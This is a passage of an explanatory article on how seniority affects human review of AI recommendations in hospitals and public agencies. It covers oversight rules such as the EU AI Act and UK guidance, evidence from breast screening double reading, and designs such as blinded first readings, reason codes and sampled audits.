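A junior's rejection of an AI recommendation is stronger evidence of an error than the specialist's own rejection if the specialist has really checked it, but the department catches far fewer errors when juniors need approval. If the specialist approves every request without looking, her signature adds no evidence to the junior's opinion. An observer who sees a senior name on the record and assumes that a senior examined the case would then overestimate the chance of an AI error. Juniors might also request approval only when they feel sure, or only when they expect the specialist to agree, and an observer couldn't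 tell which from an approved rejection.

In Allegheny County, a worker needed permission to leave a high-scoring family alone, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. An investigation of a high-scoring family is therefore weak evidence that the worker believed the score, because investigating was the easier choice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes the county's reply to people who feared that the algorithm would make the decisions: "supervisors have full discretion over call screening decisions". The reply answers that fear, but it doesn't show how free the workers under those supervisors felt to disagree.

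Sometimes a team has the last word instead of a supervisor. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county whose staff were working without a predictive model when they were observed. A supervisor there acted alone only if a child seemed to be in immediate danger, and a team settled most other cases the next day after one or two minutes of discussion. Such a short discussion gives junior members little time to object, and the first opinions could easily start an information cascade. If the county later added a risk score, a record of the team's decision wouldn't show whether several people had doubted the score or one had and the rest had followed.

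### Whether AI can back a junior against a senior

An AI recommendation could also weaken the gradient by giving a junior support for disagreeing with a senior colleague. In theory, this would often be justified. In the invented example, there is still a 61% chance that the AI was right after the specialist rejects its recommendation. If the junior then reviews the recommendation and would have accepted it, the chance rises to 68%, assuming her mistakes are independent of the specialist's. A resident who thinks the spot is a nodule therefore has good reason to say so, even to the hospital's best chest radiologist.

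Some juniors find AI reassuring. A second-year emergency medicine doctor told Abu Assab and colleagues that an AI that suggested a diagnosis the doctor might have missed would be "like having a silent supervisor". One of the London prescribers thought alerts could make junior doctors more confident. In the Korean groups, the AI's counterarguments made juniors feel less alone, and some seniors welcomed the prompt to consider another option.

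But feeling more confident and less alone doesn't necessarily give a junior more influence. In the Korean study, the seniors still usually got their way, and the juniors who spoke through the AI felt they had less influence than before. None of these studies includes a case of a junior doctor using an AI's recommendation to change a consultant's decision. The Korean AI argued against the majority whatever the merits of the case, so the seniors had little reason to treat its opinion as evidence. Diagnostic software with a known record of accuracy might give a junior stronger support.

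Junior doctors could also defer to the software as they do to a superior. A consultant surgeon in Jordan said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually easy to spot, partly because the junior sounds unsure, whereas an AI can sound confident when it is wrong and a junior "may not feel able to question it". Seventeen of the 22 people in that study had similar worries about confident errors. An AI recommendation may help a junior who disagrees with a consultant if it supports her view. If the AI and the consultant agree, she has to contradict both, and the consultant's agreement will look to her like independent confirmation of the AI's flag even if the consultant accepted it out of habit.

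## Designing oversight when reviewers differ in rank

A hospital can't abolish rank, but it can decide when a radiologist sees the software's flag, whether the next reader learns who she is, and what happens when she rejects the flag and a senior colleague disagrees. Legislators and regulators have left most of these choices to the organisations that use AI. They have set some conditions on who may act as a reviewer, but these concern competence and authority, not seniority.

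### What the rules ask of a reviewer

In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* requires providers, which develop AI systems, to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires deployers, which use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

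Neither article applies yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date probably applies to the lung software. The software's duties under the Act could still change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission may limit the Act where a sector's own rules already have similar requirements.

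Article 26 requires both competence and authority, but of the two radiologists who disagreed about the spot in the earlier example, the head of department may lack the competence and the younger chest specialist may lack the authority. The hospital can give the specialist authority by changing its procedures, but it can't give the head of department years of daily chest reading. Some organisations don't seem to check for both. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

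Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore prevent action on a match, whatever their rank, but only if they work separately. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most obvious uses of the technology.

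UK data protection law restricts significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation that wants to avoid those restrictions has to show that its reviewer does more than sign. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, asks for a reviewer with the discretion and authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer must be meaningfully involved in every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, similarly asks for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

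California's SB 1120, a 2024 law on health insurance, is more specific about expertise. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. It is somewhat unclear whether physicians must also be competent in the specific issue. The law doesn't require a senior physician, and this rule doesn't apply to approvals. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) states that the professional must also make an individual determination for each member of a health plan.

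| Rule | Expertise it asks for | Authority it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence and training | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Competence and training, in two people | Yes, for both |
| UK draft guidance | Training and qualification to understand the system | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| California's SB 1120 | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Not a separate condition, but only these people may refuse care |

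A first-year resident or a department head could fail any of these tests. The rules also include little about the next person who reads the verdict, so a hospital could satisfy all of them and still have a system in which everyone copies the consultant.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's output appears

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before judging a case may never form her own opinion. The best recent evidence is an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu at Columbia University. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Physicians did too, and they deferred especially strongly when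 a language model's explanation came first.

Experience did help protect against wrong advice. When wrong advice came with a persuasive explanation, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The physicians' steady accuracy is a little hard to reconcile with their extra deference. The average over both orders may hide a loss of accuracy among physicians who saw the AI first, or physicians may have deferred more mainly when the AI was right.

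Requiring reviewers to make a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation makes more sense if the rule covers everyone, not only residents. Xu comments in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people with most to gain from AI are often the easiest to mislead, which is a reason to include residents. But the order mattered for physicians too, and a consultant who copies the software does more damage than a resident who does, because more people will believe her.

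Recording the radiologist's reading before the AI's flag appears would also give the lung physician information she doesn't have now. If the radiologist had entered "vessel" before seeing the flag and kept to it afterwards, the physician would know that the radiologist hadn't rejected the flag just because it came from software. If the radiologist accepted a flag after independently entering "nodule", her agreement would be stronger evidence than if she had recorded no earlier reading. Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less if she had read the scan before seeing the AI's output.

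A separate first reading takes time, and a busy radiologist may enter any answer just to unlock the AI's flag. Some software moves urgent scans to the top of the list, which reveals the AI's result before anyone opens the image. Independence can also increase the total number of mistakes. In the invented example, if seeing the flag first made the specialist more compliant, as in the earlier calculation, she would catch 150 of the AI's errors instead of 300, but she would make 190 mistaken rejections instead of 475. The total would fall from 675 wrong decisions to 540. The department gains from her independence only if missed errors are much more harmful than mistaken rejections, or if it treats a disagreement as a reason to look again.

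### Hiding who the first reviewer was

Breast screening services have decades of experience with a similar problem. In Europe, two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for more tests. In some services, the second reader can see what the first one decided.

In the Scottish service, second readers can also see who the first reader was. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations there by 11 readers with 1 to 20 years of experience. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. The correlation between agreement and the gap in experience was about 0.4, so the gap accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs of readers.

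This is the closest that routine clinical data come to the chest scan case, although the first reader was judging a mammogram, not an AI's recommendation. Skill alone probably does not explain the result, because two readers who agreed often just because both were good should agree equally often whichever of them went first. However, the analysis treated 81 pairings of the same 11 people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. De Vries and colleagues also could not tell when a second reader had looked at the first opinion.

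The study found no sign that higher agreement affected how many cancers the service detected. This is weak reassurance, because some pairs had read only a little over a hundred examinations together, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000. The study also had no data on cancers found between screening rounds, which are the ones both readers in a pair would have missed.

A much larger English study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres to examine what happens when the second reader can't see the first reader's decision. The software hid that decision in only 34% of cases.

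| Result | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalled, when the first had | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalled, when the first had not | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after any disagreement was settled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Women found to have cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |

The first two rows are estimates for women attending their first screen. Seeing that the first reader had chosen recall made the second reader more likely to recall, but seeing a decision not to recall made no difference. The services bring in a third opinion when the readers disagree, so if the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, no third opinion is sought.

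Hiding the first decision probably didn't cause some of the other differences. At the centres and in the sessions where the second reader couldn't see that decision, the first readers also recalled fewer women, and what the second reader saw couldn't have influenced them. The first row is better evidence because it compares how second readers responded to the same kind of first decision.

A radiologist's rejection of an AI flag may influence the next reader, despite what the second row might suggest, because it differs from a decision not to recall. When the first reader has passed a mammogram, the second reader usually has nothing in particular to look at, whereas the lung physician sees a mark on the image and knows that a colleague thinks it is wrong.

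Dutch screening data show more clearly what a hospital would gain from a truly independent second reading, and how many false alarms it would add. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a first reading of 99,013 mammograms led to 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. Second readers who couldn't see the first decision recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, with about six and a half false alarms for each additional cancer.

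The second reviewer of an AI recommendation could see the image and the AI's flag, but not the first reviewer's verdict, name or rank until she had entered her own verdict. This withholds some useful information from her, because a specialist's verdict may deserve more weight than a resident's. But the department can apply that weight after both have answered, whereas it can't recover an opinion the second reviewer never formed.

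Disagreement also creates more work. In the Scottish data, about 9 more cases per 1,000 went to a third reader for each 0.1 drop in the agreement score (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion because they would learn from it. They could learn at least as much by committing to an answer before seeing the experienced reader's. In a department of four radiologists, hiding names may not work anyway, since everyone knows who was on duty.

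### Asking for a reason

The word "rejected" doesn't show whether a radiologist relied on the image, on an old scan that the software never received, or on the patient's wishes. Choosing from a menu of those reasons, with "not sure" as another option, would take a few seconds, and an observer would learn more from the choice than from the reviewer's title.

A junior's rejection is also more likely to stand when a senior disagrees if it includes a reason, because the senior has something to answer. It's hard to dismiss "same size on a scan from ten years ago" by pointing out that a resident wrote it. Firm wording can make a weak reason persuasive, though, and none of the experiments covered so far tests whether asking for reasons makes rejections more accurate.

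If only rejections need a reason, accepting becomes the easy option. On the London ward rounds, prescribers overrode a prompt mainly because they had no time to fill in its form. A form required only for rejections would instead push reviewers towards accepting. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, avoids this imbalance in principle. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for every decision to be traceable to its grounds. In practice, a department could ask for a reason for every rejection and a random tenth of acceptances, or ask for one click in either case.

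Having to give written reasons can also make reviewers afraid to override an AI. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A resident who knows that her consultant reads every reason may likewise avoid overriding the AI. The EDPS concludes that people can override a system only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. A hospital could help reassure reviewers by having someone outside their chain of command read the reasons.

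### When a junior rejects and a senior accepts

In many departments, a senior reviewer's acceptance closes the case. Departments could instead send the disagreement to a third reader who doesn't know who took which side. Whether that is worth the effort depends heavily on the junior reviewer.

Suppose the junior and the specialist from the invented example make mistakes independently. The cautious junior in the table is the one from the earlier calculation, who rejects 10% of wrong recommendations and 0.5% of right ones. Each reviews 10,000 recommendations.

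| | Junior in the example | Cautious junior |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 2,100 | 98 |
| Cases where the specialist would accept | 1,885 | 65 |
| AI errors among those cases | 80 (4%) | 20 (31%) |
| Errors a second specialist would catch | 48 | 12 |
| Extra readings for each error caught | 39 | 5 |

For the first junior, the specialist's acceptance brings the chance of an AI error back to slightly below the 5% it was before anyone looked. A third reader would catch the 48 errors but wrongly reject about 90 correct recommendations, so sending every such case to one would not be worthwhile. For the cautious junior, the specialist's acceptance still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that the AI was wrong, and closing the case would be reckless if the patient might have cancer. Both juniors have the same title, so a rule based on rank can't distinguish them.

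The benefit also depends on the third reader. If all specialists miss the same errors, a second specialist adds nothing, and the department might do better to wait for a follow-up scan. English screening centres settled disagreements either with a third reader or, more often, with a group discussion, where rank can easily influence the decision again. In the Scottish service, the third reader sees both earlier assessments. The EDPS checklist recommends a documented tie-breaker and, if necessary, escalation to senior management. Senior managers can take responsibility for a hard choice, but they are unlikely to know whether the spot is a vessel.

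Under this arrangement, a junior reviewer's rejection of an AI recommendation stands unless an independent reader finds against it. She catches fewer AI errors if she has to get approval before rejecting.

### Checking what reviewers accepted

A department that rechecks only rejected AI recommendations learns how often each reviewer is wrong to reject one, but not how many AI errors they let through, so it can't calculate the other rate the lung physician needs. The EDPS suggests checking a sample of decision logs, for instance 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome.

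In the invented example, a 10% sample of the specialist's 9,225 acceptances would contain about 20 of the 200 errors she missed. Finding 20 would be consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 120 to 310. Even if the department had correctly checked all her rejections, it would know only that she catches between 49% and 71% of AI errors. It would also have to reread about 46 accepted cases to find each AI error, compared with fewer than three rejected cases.

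Sampling is the only one of these measures that can show that a respected consultant accepts every AI recommendation, even though it looks wasteful. The sample should therefore include the most senior people at the same rate as everyone else. Sampling can add to case-by-case review but can't replace it, since the ICO says spot checks don't amount to meaningful involvement in the decisions nobody checked.

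The EDPS recommends regularly inserting artificial anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly people respond, as well as testing people without the system. A department would learn about as much from fifty planted errors as from months of ordinary work about a reviewer's ability to catch those kinds of errors. But somebody has to invent them, and invented errors may be easier to spot than the ones the software actually makes. Planted errors must also never reach a real patient's record.

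### Weighting reviewers by record

Once a department has checked some rejections, it can weight a reviewer's verdict by her record and use rank only as a starting point. An upheld rejection is one that later evidence or an independent review has shown to be right. The simplest method treats the starting assumption as if it were a number of cases already seen:

estimated share upheld = (assumed upheld + observed upheld) / (assumed cases + observed cases)

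Suppose the department expects, before it has any results, that independent reviewers will uphold 2 in 10 of a junior's rejections and 4 in 10 of a specialist's. These figures are invented, but they are close to the 17% and 42% for junior residents and professors in the Seoul ear study. The reviewers then check 20 of the junior's rejections and 20 of the specialist's.

| | Junior | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
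| Starting assumption | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Upheld so far | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Combined | 14 of 30 (47%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 95% range for the true share | 29% to 64% | 15% to 47% |

At least on this evidence, the junior's rejection now deserves more weight than the specialist's. Her estimated share is less extreme than her raw record of 60%, because some of her results over 20 cases could be luck. The two reviewers' ranges overlap, but her true share has roughly a nine in ten chance of being higher than the specialist's.

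How quickly a reviewer's record should outweigh their title depends on how many cases the starting assumption counts as, which was 10 here. If the department had kept the same starting percentages but counted them as 100 cases, the estimates would be 27% for the junior and 38% for the specialist, so the specialist's would still be higher. The two estimates are equal when the assumption counts as 35 cases. A department should choose this number by looking at how much reviewers of the same rank have differed in the past. The more alike they have performed, the more weight the title should get.

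The method also assumes that the checked rejections are a fair sample, and this is where it could most easily fail. If doctors order follow-up scans mainly for patients who still worry them, the checked rejections won't be typical. If the people checking know who made each rejection, their opinion of juniors will affect the junior's record. Reviewers also have to be judging the same version of the software throughout, so earlier rejections count for less after an update.

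Even a fair sample can mislead if the reviewers get different cases. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of both reviewers' cases. Then 47% and 30% correspond to likelihood ratios of about 17 and 8, and the junior is the better judge of the AI. But if the software is wrong in 10% of the junior's cases, perhaps because she works nights and sees more blurred emergency scans, her ratio is also about 8, and the whole difference between the reviewers comes from the rota. A department can reduce this problem by comparing reviewers on similar cases or by giving everyone the same planted cases.

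Real records will usually contain few checked cases. At the invented rates, a specialist who reviews 1,000 recommendations a year rejects about 78. If later evidence settles a quarter of those, she has about 19 checked rejections after a year, and a resident who moves on after three months has far fewer. Breast screening has the same problem, even with many more cases per reader. English readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, but Cooper and colleagues found cancer in only 0.86% of women. At that rate, 5,000 mammograms would include about 43 cancers. An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, couldn't assess every pair of radiologists because some had read too few cases together.

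For these reasons, the record is better used to choose which rejections to recheck than published as a score beside a doctor's name. A published score would also give reviewers a reason to reject only the most obvious errors, which would raise the share of their rejections that are upheld but let more errors through. A department can make this harder to do by reporting both that share and the number of missed errors found in the acceptance sample.

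### Rejections as evidence about the software

Rejections are useful to deployers and providers as well as to the next reader. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems, pass relevant information to providers, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides, document how often operators agree with one another, and use user feedback in retraining or updates.

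A developer could use a rejected flag as a training example by labelling the image "no nodule". In the invented example, doing this with unchecked rejections would produce mostly wrong labels, because 2,375 of the 2,875 rejections by the specialist and the junior are mistaken. An engineer might understandably drop the junior's rejections as noise, since 90% of them are wrong.

But that would also drop 200 of the 500 AI errors that the two reviewers caught. If the developer then counted the junior's rejected cases as correct AI answers, the software would be trained to treat those 200 errors as correct, along with the 500 that both reviewers accepted. Over time it would repeat the errors the reviewers miss, and their agreement with it would look like improvement. The developer should also check the reason codes, since a rejection made because the patient refused treatment should never become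 a label on the image.

A monitoring system that counts only consultants' rejections loses more information if juniors and seniors see different patients. If residents read all the scans taken at night, for example, the system will show no night-time errors, however badly the software performs, and a manager could conclude that the software works well at night.

A pattern of junior rejections can be informative even when each one is weak evidence. If a fault in one scanner made half of the software's recommendations on its images wrong, the junior would reject about 60 of the next 200 recommendations from that scanner instead of her usual 42, a rise that chance would rarely produce. An equally large rise could mean that a new resident is less skilled or has heard bad things about the software, so the system has to keep the cases and somebody has to look at them.

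A general decline is harder to detect this way. If the software's error rate doubled uniformly from 5% to 10%, the junior's rejection rate would rise only from 21% to 22%, while the specialist's would rise from 7.75% to 10.5%, so the specialist's rejections are much better data for this purpose. A sensible compromise is to keep every rejection, send a random sample from each rank for independent checking, and train only on the checked ones.

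### What rank is still good for

Measuring skill takes a lot of work. For every 10,000 recommendations, checking all of the specialist's rejections and a tenth of her acceptances requires about 1,700 extra readings, and checking the junior's the same way would require about 2,900. A small hospital may not have anyone to do them. Rank is easy to look up, and in some of the reader studies it predicted whose rejections were more reliable. A new reviewer has no record, so training and experience are a reasonable basis for the starting assumption about their skill.

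Rank also settles disagreements quickly. If a patient may be bleeding into the brain, a department can't wait for a third reader who doesn't know the names of the first two, so everyone has to know in advance who makes the decision.

The argument from accountability is partly right. A consultant can answer to the patient, the hospital and a court in a way that a resident on a three-month placement can't, and may be the only person with enough standing to have faulty software switched off. The EDPS thinks operators should be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal, but that is hard to arrange for a first-year doctor. Accountability gives the consultant a good claim to decide what happens to the patient, but it doesn't make her right about the image, so it is no reason to treat her opinion as proof that the software was right or wrong.

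With little extra work, a hospital can let the consultant's decision stand for now while recording the resident's rejection of the AI recommendation, the reason for it, and the fact that the disagreement is unresolved. The lung physician who opens the file two weeks later would then see that two radiologists read the spot differently, and could order another scan without accusing anyone of a mistake.
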